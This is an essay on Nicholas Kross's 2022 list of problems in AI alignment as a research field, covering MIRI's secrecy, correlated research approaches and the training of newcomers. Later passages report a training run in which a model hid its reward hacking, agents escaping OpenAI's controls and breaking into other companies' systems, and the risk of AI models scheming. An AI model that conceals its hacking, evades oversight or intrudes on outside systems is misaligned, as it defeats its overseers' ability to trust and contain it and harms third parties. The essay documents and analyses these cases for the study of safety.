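# Nicholas Kross's 2022 List of Problems in AI Alignment as a Research Field

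## The post and the state of the field in June 2022

*A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* is an essay by Nicholas Kross, published on 21 June 2022, that takes about six minutes to read. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, including systems more capable than people. The essay's seven numbered points concern the people and institutions behind the research rather than technical proposals: which organisation newcomers looked to, what became of its failed ideas, how similar the rival approaches were, and how people could learn the work.

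The essay appeared on Kross's own blog and, the same day, on two public discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, focuses on reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and whose donors paid for much of the alignment research of the time. The post drew about 75 points and 12 comments on LessWrong, and 16 points and 10 comments on the EA Forum. Points are readers' votes, and established users' votes count for more. This was a modest reception for that month. Two days earlier, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had posted a reply to Yudkowsky that reached about 900 points on LessWrong, and an essay on lessons from software security, posted within the same hour as Kross's, reached about 360.

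Kross wrote bluntly, in fragments and asides, with a swear word in one heading. The last point is a set of bullets under the heading "Concluding paragraph because you have a crippling addiction to prose". Kross also had a personal stake in the subject. Kross had asked on the EA Forum in October 2021 whether it was "crunch time" yet and who could help, and the June list includes Kross among the people taking odd career and financial risks so that they could one day afford to work on alignment full-time. A May 2023 post explained why that had not yet happened. Someone in that position can see how the field treats applicants much better than what goes on inside its organisations.

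### A small field and its best-known institute

The worry behind the field is that a powerful enough AI, built without sufficient understanding, would pursue something its makers never intended and endanger humanity. LessWrong's *AI* reference page defines alignment slightly more broadly than above, as making powerful AI systems fit human values and interests. The difference matters little in this debate, though it matters in others because an AI's makers may have bad aims.

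Few people worked on AI alignment in 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from September of that year, counted about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 others in AI safety, a broader term that includes policy and related work. Earlier estimates were usually about 100. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, still gave roughly that figure in 2022, describing ten groups of about ten researchers each, compared with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. The two counts probably differ in whom they include, but either way there were few organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) kept the estimate for 2022 and put the later total at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical positions.

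The best known of those names was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI (2024) says its mission is to address the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI. In 2022 it was still mainly a research organisation and kept much of its research private.

Kross's post is about field-building, this community's term for recruiting, training, funding and organising researchers rather than doing the research itself. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* page lists tasks such as introducing new people to the risk, teaching them the existing literature and maintaining the funding systems.

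### Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin"

Sixteen days before Kross's post, Yudkowsky (2022) published a much longer and gloomier list on LessWrong. *AGI ruin* gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking, would kill everyone. Most of them concern the technical problem. The central argument is that scientists usually get hard things right after many failures, but the first failure with a sufficiently powerful and misaligned system would leave nobody to try again. Researchers would therefore have to succeed the first time they tried to align a system that powerful, using methods they could test only on weaker ones.

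The closing points of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* are about alignment researchers. In point 38 of the copy on MIRI's website, he writes that the field "is not making real progress". He argues that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because apparent success brings publications and grants, and avoid the harder, less pleasant problems that would kill people. This goes uncorrected because nobody in the field can reliably tell real progress from its imitation. He thinks a billion dollars more would buy "mostly noise".

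Points 39 to 41 concern talent. Yudkowsky considers it essential to notice lethal difficulties without waiting for someone else to argue for them. He links this skill to the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways one's own plan could fail or be broken, and admits that he does not know how to train it into others. He argues that money cannot buy it either. Paying famous scientists $5 million apiece would fail, he says, because they made their names in fields where results quickly prove right or wrong. Alignment offers no such feedback, and the funders could not judge the work. He allows that strong young researchers who have done the reading stand a better chance than a random person. He would also have more hope, though not much, for a scheme that separated large rewards promised to anyone who turns out to have done good work from speculative payments to people who might do some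 later. In point 41, he says that a core researcher would have been able to write the whole list unprompted. In his view, the fact that nobody else had written it showed that nobody else could.

In point 42, Yudkowsky wrote that a civilisation on course to survive would already have a written, public plan, and that he knew of no candidate without obvious holes. In point 43, he described "surviving worlds" where many people routinely raise possible disasters, whoever proposes a plan takes responsibility for finding its flaws, and half the physicists who went into string theory in our world went into alignment instead. The phrase reflects a way of arguing he had already used in April 2022, which is to imagine the possible histories in which humanity survives, ask what people in them would be doing at this stage, and compare that with what people are doing in ours.

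Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of this picture two months later, in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Points 39 and 42 were among those they disagreed with most. One respondent thought it "wild" to suppose that progress needs people who came up with all the arguments themselves, since every existing research field is a counterexample. Others thought humanity could survive without the kind of plan Yudkowsky had in mind. The respondents were split over points 38, 41 and 43, and on point 40 one asked what anyone had tried. Eight people from one company are a small sample, and some answered from one-line summaries. The summary of point 43 covers only the claim that too few people have noticed or understood the risks, and omits the surviving worlds.

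Point 38 has since become harder to defend without qualification. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also from 2026, estimates that the work is perhaps 10 to 20% done, with real advances on language models but progress too slow to finish in time. Both are judgements that rest on advances with systems weaker than the ones Yudkowsky feared, but they show that informed people now see progress where he saw almost none.

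### The seven points

Kross uses the phrase "surviving worlds", or its singular, three times in the June list and mostly accepts Yudkowsky's pessimism. But Kross asks what this world could reorganise, whereas Yudkowsky described what a doomed world lacks. The seven points are as follows.

1. For a decade or more, people who had read that AI safety mattered and wanted to donate or find a job turned to MIRI by default. Other groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, did not work on alignment alone.
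2. MIRI was secretive and published few accounts of why its approaches had failed. Outsiders could neither check its conclusions nor learn from its mistakes.
3. The newer groups (Redwood Research, ARC, Anthropic and Ought) differed from MIRI but resembled each other. The field needed many more uncorrelated approaches, meaning approaches that do not share the assumptions that would make them all fail together.
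4. Organisations hired people who were already good at alignment, and hardly anyone paid beginners to become good. Newcomers had to study unpaid, beside a job or a degree, before they could hope for a grant.
5. Some alignment ideas are infohazards, true information that could do harm if it spread, for instance because the same idea makes AI more capable. Researchers need to share such ideas and to keep them secret, and MIRI, which could have managed both by being open on the inside and closed to the outside, had not lived up to that role.
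6. Vanity and worry about status kept clever people from proposing ideas that were strange, simple or half-finished.
7. The community's regard for polished prose discouraged people who think better than they write. Wider acceptance of bullet points would let them in, and would make it harder for good style to pass for good thinking.

The points are more closely connected than the casual form suggests. Point 2 breaks off after saying that blind trust in MIRI's approach is "bad because...", and the heading of point 3 gives the reason: if everyone defers to one institute, everyone inherits its errors. More approaches need more researchers, which leads to point 4. More researchers in more places make secrets harder to keep, which is the difficulty in point 5. Point 6 is connected to point 2, since someone who suspects that MIRI has already tried an idea and quietly dropped it has little reason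 to risk looking foolish by suggesting it. Point 7 offers one small practical remedy for point 6.

Much of this therefore depends on MIRI's central place in the field. If MIRI had lost that place by mid-2022, points 1, 2 and 5 describe a problem that was already passing, and part of the explanation for point 6 no longer holds. Points 4 and 7 would still apply, because a beginner without an income and a reader overawed by good prose have the same trouble whichever organisation leads.

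Kross answered Yudkowsky almost directly in several of the proposals. On training, Kross argued that if people can learn the security mindset at all, a system that makes them learn it alone and unpaid is a bad one. Kross thought the field should test applicants for whatever can't be taught and teach the rest, and wanted programmes outside universities that pay people to study full-time even when they have little to show yet. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about money, which concerned buying results from people who are already famous, but someone would still have to judge the beginners. On secrecy, Kross suggested several small teams within MIRI working on different approaches or, failing that, a closed annual conference or more MIRIx groups, the local workshops that MIRI supported.

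Point 3 is harder to reconcile with "AGI Ruin". Kross urged the field to "let schools proliferate with little evidence", arguing that collecting evidence about dangerous AI is itself dangerous. But if Yudkowsky was right that nobody could tell progress from noise, more schools would produce more of both, and Kross proposed no way to sort them. Kross's essay does raise two other objections to the proposal, that the field might lack the money or time for such a wide search and that the answer might lie further along the paths researchers were already on.

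### What the list rests on

Kross based the list on reading and personal experience, extended by analogy, and collected no data. It has no counts of rejected applicants, grants awarded or papers published, and no interviews with staff at MIRI or elsewhere. Kross used the many incompatible interpretations of quantum mechanics and the thought experiments of early twentieth-century physics to illustrate the variety that alignment ought to have, and cryptography to show that a field full of cautious people can still be inventive. The point about vanity drew on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton on how general methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise. Kross suspected that Yudkowsky's use of Einstein as an example had led readers to think that only a solution in one or two brilliant papers was worth offering.

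Analogies like these can make a suggestion plausible, but they cannot show that it was true of alignment in 2022. Physicists produced many interpretations of quantum mechanics, but having many did not necessarily bring them closer to the right one. Kross partly concedes this by saying the example gives both more hope and less hope.

Kross made the post's claims tentatively. Kross qualified the remark that MIRI had published few autopsies of its failures with "to my knowledge", and added in a footnote that MIRI might have done better in secret. In the EA Forum thread, a commenter objected that MIRI's research and Anthropic's were wildly different. Kross conceded "60%" of the point and explained that he had meant to contrast MIRI with a cluster of groups closer to Christiano's thinking. When the same commenter wrote that competent beginners could get funding quite easily, Kross replied, "Big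 if true".

Some of the seven points can be checked against grant records, publications and the histories of the organisations. The sixth is harder to check because nobody can count the ideas that people were too embarrassed to post. Two days after the list appeared, Aryeh Englander opened a LessWrong thread for half-baked AI safety ideas, and it gathered 63 comments. Plenty of people were therefore willing to offer a rough idea once invited, which is roughly equal evidence for and against Kross's complaint.

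## Reliance on one institute and its secrecy

Points 1, 2 and 5 of Kross's list form a causal chain. Donors and applicants turned to MIRI by default, and MIRI published little about its failures because it worried about infohazards. Researchers elsewhere therefore had to repeat its mistakes or take its conclusions on trust. This harm depends on MIRI being both dominant and secretive, and would be much smaller if MIRI had many strong rivals or wrote up its failures.

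The part about donors was already out of date in 2022. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the institute received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to effective altruism, about $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied more than two thirds of the money, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. Newcomers may still have thought of MIRI first, but MIRI later recalled that it often sent researchers and engineers to Redwood Research if they did not fit its own unusual vacancies.

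### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep each result inside MIRI unless they decided to release it, usually because they expected it to make AI safer.

Soares explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for a calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. It does not make computers faster, and an alignment idea of this kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but people relied on it to build programs that can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would produce, so he wanted long delays before any release.

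Soares's other reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. He and other MIRI researchers said they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, because in public they shied away from any idea whose risks they had not yet checked. Explaining half-formed work to outsiders also took time and helped them little. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. So MIRI would have published less than Kross wanted even if nobody had worried about infohazards.

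Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks, which cover much of what Kross later complained about. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, would get less outside criticism, and would give donors less evidence of whether its work deserved support. He called these drawbacks substantial and expected MIRI to face most of them in full, but predicted that the policy would speed up the research overall.

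### The failure MIRI announced

Two years later, Soares reported in the 2020 update that the main project had "largely failed". The project had sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train most modern systems. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

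Kross was therefore right that MIRI had published few post-mortems, but MIRI had said on its blog eighteen months before Kross's post that its largest project had failed, and had roughly described what the project was for. It withheld the designs, the tests and the places where they broke down, which were the useful part. A researcher planning something similar would learn that a capable team had given up, but not what to do differently. Soares's uncertainty about the cause of the failure makes the secrecy worse, because outsiders could not help him find it.

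MIRI kept some of its work public throughout. In 2020 its researchers published Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing a situation into an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, spent much of that year writing publicly about debate and amplification, approaches associated with Christiano rather than Yudkowsky. MIRI warned, though, that its public work was not representative of its work as a whole.

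### Sharing ideas without spreading them

Kross's first proposed remedy for the conflict between sharing ideas and keeping them secret was for MIRI to run several small teams with different approaches. MIRI had considered a nearly identical idea in 2020, when one of the possible futures it sketched was to become a home for varied research projects whose members would learn from one another. Nothing on that scale followed. MIRI described 2021 and 2022 as years of looking for better plans, with modest support for its older programmes.

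Kross also wanted MIRI to coordinate the field's confidential work, whereas Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI was not trying to build the field at all, only to solve the problem. Soares did, however, invite people who cared about the same questions to get in touch or join.

Kross's fallback proposals were a closed annual conference and more local MIRIx groups. These would reach people whom MIRI would never hire, but each additional person could leak secrets. If, for illustration, each member had a one per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak would be about ten per cent in a group of ten and 63 per cent in a group of a hundred. Local groups are riskier than the conference because their members are mostly newcomers whom nobody has had time to get to know. They might be a good place to discuss failed ideas that are no longer sensitive, but MIRI could have published those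 instead.

### The argument over secrecy

Kross's readers disagreed about whether MIRI still mattered enough for its secrecy to do harm. One LessWrong commenter said that Redwood and Anthropic were the two leading organisations and that MIRI was in a technical rut. Another answered, with some hesitation, that most serious research on the risk still seemed to come from people linked to MIRI, while most other groups wrote "hacky math-free papers". Neither gave figures. Both could have been right, since people trained or supported by an institute can do good work while the institute itself is stuck. A third commenter thought secrecy about alignment research was "just crazy", because the companies building AI could not use safety results they had never seen.

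In the longest exchange, on the EA Forum, one commenter argued that MIRI's secrecy made little sense given its own beliefs. If dangerous AI was near and MIRI had made little progress, humanity was probably lost either way, and bringing in many more collaborators would at least improve the odds. The other commenter, who disclaimed any real knowledge of MIRI, replied that if very little time was left, one of the few remaining plans was to build a safe AI yourself, and nobody would publish the work for that. They added that alignment research might be so entangled with other AI research that sharing it would advance capabilities. The first commenter accepted some of this but thought it arrogant to expect a small, isolated group to beat an entire industry whose members were in effect collaborating.

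Secrecy is justified only if MIRI's results are valuable to people building AI and hard for them to find on their own, and if MIRI has some way of using the results itself. Publishing them would make sense only if outsiders could do something useful with the material, and if the benefit of their work outweighed any help to careless developers. Failures are usually the safest results to publish on either view, but a method that MIRI dropped because nobody could align it might still appeal to someone who did not care about alignment.

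Both commenters assumed that dangerous AI was close but drew opposite conclusions. In the 2018 update, Soares wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas were less likely to influence AI capabilities, so the danger of releasing them mattered less. He kept the secrecy policy because MIRI's staff were uncertain, and disagreed, about how much time was left. By 2022 its leaders thought AGI would arrive too soon for their research to keep up, which removed much of that reason. The plan to build a safe AI alone would still have justified secrecy, but the strategy MIRI published in 2017 was to share its insights with leading developers.

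Kross took a middle position in the thread, writing that secrecy made sense to the extent that AI safety resembled the Manhattan Project, and less sense to the extent that it resembled the development of theoretical physics. Another commenter had just cited Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory, which other mathematicians spent years on because he would barely explain it. MIRI compares itself to Faraday, which puts it on the physics side of Kross's distinction. Soares drew the opposite lesson from that history, that small and isolated groups often make the early advances. But Maxwell said he found his equations by reading Faraday's work, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept it private.

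The best evidence on whether secrecy sped up the research comes from Abram Demski, a former staff member. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that highly secretive work had left him somewhat burned out. Staff had always assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but he never knew what. His impression, which he noted some at MIRI did not share, was that secret research goes significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He still believed that some work, roughly the kind that could advance dangerous capabilities, should stay private. This is one person's impression, and MIRI might have failed just as completely if its research had been public. But Soares had predicted a speed-up in 2018, and by 2020 he was citing slow progress as a reason for giving up.

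### From research to campaigning

In a 2022 LessWrong thread, someone asked whether it was encouraging that Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped concentrating on alignment research. A MIRI staff member answered "Discouraged," explaining that the two felt their past efforts had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to put the institute behind. Some colleagues continued with older lines of work. The same person said that MIRI was now pushing to publish more of its thinking, so its secrecy was already loosening around the time of Kross's complaint. However, MIRI mostly released strategy and argument, not the detailed record of failed research that Kross had asked for.

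MIRI then moved away from the position Kross had described. In its newsletter in 2024, Harlan Stewart wrote that its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Soares became president, Malo Bourgon became chief executive, and a new team began to study the technical side of regulation. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update, where she argued that MIRI had more to offer through research than through publicity over the medium to long term.

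In the update, MIRI had promised to continue alignment research and expand the research team. By mid-2024, it had closed its agent foundations team. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would work, had long been the institute's main subject. Demski lost his job when the team closed and planned to continue the same research publicly.

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter on the EA Forum asked for a list of its recent outputs and budgets, with at least a rough description of any project too dangerous to explain. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason no complete list existed. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one, and that donors who preferred a specific product should give it less. When asked for examples, the employee counted the agent foundations work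 and a recent book as successes. The employee also described a large research push, dated to 2020 and 2021, as the right bet, but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee's lessons were that projects need an owner with a clear vision and that small, well-defined ones succeed more often. The employee apologised that this felt "sort of useless". Kross had already complained in 2022 that MIRI wrote up its general mistakes but left out the technical ones.

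MIRI is now best known for a public campaign. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in September 2025 and that a congressman held it up in the House of Representatives the following January. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. A donor who wants to fund a campaign against superhuman AI might well choose MIRI, but someone looking for a first job in technical alignment would have little reason to start there.

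### Whether the AI companies have taken MIRI's place

A 2026 comment under the LessWrong essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* estimated that more than half of the field's talent, measured by researchers' ability rather than their number, now works at the companies building the most advanced AI. The commenter, evidently one of the people who run the site, gave no calculation, so the figure is an informed guess. The commenter worried that these companies' commercial interests influence what the whole field believes about how hard alignment is and whether the work is on track, and thought the world might be better off if several existing fields studied the problem separately, even if they reasoned less well. A reader objected that scattered groups are usually easier to co-opt, since conquerors throughout history have played divided opponents against each other.

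Researchers at a company can make up a large share of a small field and still be a small part of the company. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the companies' systems.

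In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio is also recruiting researchers for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs. He admitted that there are real reasons to stay at the companies, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. That access makes dependence on the companies different from the earlier dependence on MIRI. MIRI held back ideas, which a clever outsider might have worked out alone. The companies also control the models and computing power, without which an outsider often cannot repeat an experiment even after reading about it.

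They do publish some failures in more detail than MIRI did. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa described a training run in which Google had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, or scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent, while the signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the error, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google was reporting on a small run that was not part of any product, so the admission did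 it little harm. Still, another developer can read it and avoid the same mistake, which is what Kross wanted from MIRI.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about a more embarrassing failure. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, who are campaigning against the companies, AI agents began escaping OpenAI's controls in May 2026 and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. OpenAI gave a partial explanation at the end of July. In August, outsiders learned, partly from an investigation by METR, that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

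## Too few independent approaches, and reluctance to propose new ones

In point 3, Kross grouped Redwood, ARC, Anthropic and Ought together because all four worked on things that would interest Paul Christiano: corrigibility (making an AI accept correction), the machine-learning methods of the day, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result. Kross claimed that these approaches' chances of success were correlated, but did not predict that they would fail.

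Kross thought a surviving world would have at least as many theories of alignment as there are interpretations of quantum mechanics. Kross argued that new schools of alignment need not add risk as long as their work stays theoretical, just as physicists' thought experiments endangered nobody. But physicists can leave open which interpretation is true, because most of them predict the same results and the equations work either way, whereas someone about to switch on a powerful AI has to decide which theory of alignment to rely on.

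### What an independent approach is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates Kross's argument. Suppose researchers are pursuing ten approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. If the approaches are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

Now suppose all ten approaches depend on the same assumption, which has an 80% chance of being false. Each approach still has a 5% chance of success overall, so it must have a 25% chance if the assumption holds. The chance of at least one success is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or about 19%. Adding more approaches that depend on this assumption cannot raise it above 20%.

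An eleventh approach that needs the same assumption adds 0.3 percentage points. An independent one with only a 1% chance of success adds 0.8 points, so it is the better choice even though it is one-fifth as likely to work. If its chance is below roughly 0.35%, it adds less than another approach that needs the shared assumption. This threshold quantifies Kross's caveat about searching further along the existing paths, since an idea is not worth funding just because it is strange.

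The result also depends heavily on how likely the shared assumption is to be false. If that probability were 10% instead of 80%, the ten approaches would have a 39% chance of producing at least one success, almost as high as if they were independent. Kross's argument therefore holds only if the newer groups share an assumption that is probably wrong, as well as a style of work.

### Were the approaches really so similar?

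Kross conceded "60%" to the EA Forum commenter, who had contrasted MIRI with Anthropic, whereas point 3 compared the newer groups with each other. MIRI's difference from the newer groups still has some value. If the ten approaches in the example fell into two sets of five, with each set depending on its own assumption that is 80% likely to be false, the chance of at least one success would rise from 19% to 28%.

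A LessWrong commenter doubted that similarity was a bad sign, and quoted an interview with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth said that people's views tend to converge the longer they work in the field. He said that he, Christiano and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had started from very different places and ended up with basically the same problem of what abstractions are and where human concepts come from. The commenter concluded that researchers should not vary their approaches for variety's sake. Abram Demski later wrote, in a passage reproduced in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), that after years of drifting apart, he and his usual colleagues, including Garrabrant, found themselves in "a shared space". Such agreement is good evidence if people reached it separately, but these researchers talked to each other and published on the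 same forum, so some of it may be mutual influence.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, described 24 organisations, academic labs and projects. Kross's four groups used different techniques. Redwood trained models against examples designed to make them fail, Ought supervised how a system reasoned rather than what it concluded, and ARC, a team of three, worked mostly on theory. But Anthropic, Ought, OpenAI and Conjecture all planned to use language models to speed up or automate alignment research. By the survey's rough figures, those last four organisations had about 95 staff in total, while MIRI had 11 researchers and Wentworth's line of work had about two.

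In a comment that Larsen and Lifland copied into the survey, Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, described a few agendas operating at scale, mostly interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). He also saw a long tail of very diverse ideas, each with one to three people and no institution behind it. So the variety Kross wanted already existed in 2022, but very few people were working on it. Kross was not alone in seeing the problem, since Conjecture was running Refine, an incubator meant to produce "decorrelated" research bets.

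Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) published *Understanding AI alignment research* two weeks before Kross's list appeared. They used software to sort about 3,200 articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and labelled the five resulting clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The foundations cluster, the oldest part of the field, had 988 articles. Its five most prolific authors had written up to 444 of them, or fewer if they wrote some together. The clusters show that people wrote about different subjects, but this is weak evidence against Kross's claim because articles on different subjects can still share an assumption.

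In 2022 Soares reviewed a variety of research proposals for such a shared weakness. He argued that the field was neglecting one hard problem, which is that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not. Soares ran MIRI and was mostly judging other people's work, but his complaint is more specific than Kross's.

The most direct test is Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or models that only pretend to be aligned during training. Dung and Mai judged that training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. They found two related methods, one where an AI gives the ratings and one where a weaker AI is the teacher, vulnerable to the same five and to AIs colluding with one another.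 All three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models.

The techniques with different weaknesses cost more, and Dung and Mai doubt that companies racing each other will pay for them. IDA is one of these more expensive techniques, although Kross had named it as something the similar groups had in common. Dung and Mai are inconsistent about IDA, since their summary table marks it as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that both could happen. They base their judgements on theoretical argument and call them exploratory. These judgements support Kross's point about the methods in everyday use and suggest that cost is a large part of why those methods are similar.

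### Why funding more newcomers does not buy variety

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), published eleven weeks after Kross's list, Wentworth (who posts as johnswentworth) argued that paying everyone who wants to try alignment research would not work as a way to get many different bets. This approach is a form of hits-based funding, which backs many projects that will probably fail because a few successes could repay the total cost. Wentworth argued that it requires uncorrelated bets, which newcomers do not supply.

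Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. The helper AI might interpret another model, find problems in another model's plans, or help design an aligned system. Newcomers who are less familiar with the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they stop appearing. Those with a background in theory or older AI research tend to reinvent methods that infer what people want from their behavior. He started with one of these methods himself.

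He also guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He thought they progress faster if they keep looking for flaws in their own plans, and slower if they concentrate on a single organisation's agenda. He expected progress to be slow at Redwood and OpenAI, and fast at DeepMind and Conjecture, where colleagues disagreed more. Working on related problems first had saved him three or four years, but that work had itself taken about five.

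Wentworth tried to shorten this path for about a dozen people at MATS, a mentored training programme, in the summer of 2022. Participants proposed plans and looked for ways those plans would fail, argued in teams, and changed projects several times. They also spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea, which he called training a "shoulder John", and a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky. His impression was that the programme saved the median participant about three years. He described all of this as subjective and tentative, and he was assessing his own teaching without a comparison group.

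The replies to Wentworth raised three separate problems:

- Evan Hubinger did not think the common ideas were bad. He called them reasonable directions that nobody yet knew how to make work, and said newcomers go wrong by treating "entire research topics unto themselves" as if they were solutions.
- Radford Neal thought the missing step might be to notice that an old reason for rejecting an idea was wrong. A newcomer finds that easier when the reason is in a paper than when a mentor gives it in person. Wentworth answered that he gave his students little feedback on their ideas, so that they would not defer to him, and preferred them to practise with peers.
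- Jan Kulveit suspected that too many people had already trained a "shoulder Eliezer", which pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms, and that this had harmed research on average. Wentworth replied that his students kept the two apart. When he disagreed with one of them, the student would say that the imagined John had disagreed too.

Kulveit's objection is the most serious for Kross's purposes, because a programme that teaches every newcomer to imagine the same two critics may leave them all with the same blind spots, even if it helps them discard bad ideas.

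Kross accepted Wentworth's argument the day it appeared, adding an edit to point 3 on 9 September 2022 that links to the post as the explanation of why "just fund randos" is not the answer. In a comment on the post, Kross wrote that someone had done the "shoulder John" exercise with Kross at an effective altruism conference, and that this and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky had helped turn Kross away from some bad ideas. Kross said these had been research topics rather than ideas, the same problem Hubinger identified. The edit keeps the call for more variety but rejects the easiest way to get it.

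### AI-assisted alignment research in 2026

Using AI to do alignment research, which Wentworth put first on his list of bad ideas, now produces results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak AI can usefully teach a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. The nine copies closed 97% of it in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding, but it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its full-scale models.

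In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, without lowering the models' scores on the general abilities tested. The fixes also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for six experienced researchers. The comparison favours Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that giving Claude human-written ideas to start from did not improve its results.

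These AI researchers had the problem Kross described. When Anthropic did not give the nine copies different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Vague hints were enough to make their ideas more varied. In the August study, 98% of Claude's proposals for reducing flattery used the same published technique. A developer can change a prompt far more easily than a field can change its recruits, so variety may now be easier to get, provided someone asks for it.

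All of this work had a score that the AI could try to raise. Wentworth was thinking of systems more capable than people, for which nobody has such a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next, and people and AIs together estimate the chance that the new one is scheming, or secretly working against its makers. The plan works only if the first generation isn't already scheming. This is a shared assumption like the one in the example, and every project that hands alignment research to AI depends on something similar.

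### Vanity, odd ideas and bullet points

In point 6, Kross blamed part of the shortage of new approaches on embarrassment. Kross read Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as partly about vanity, with clever researchers overlooking simple solutions because they expect a good one to be complicated. Kross advised anyone holding back, whether because of Einstein's example or because MIRI might already have tried the idea, to develop even half-baked ideas into formatted papers.

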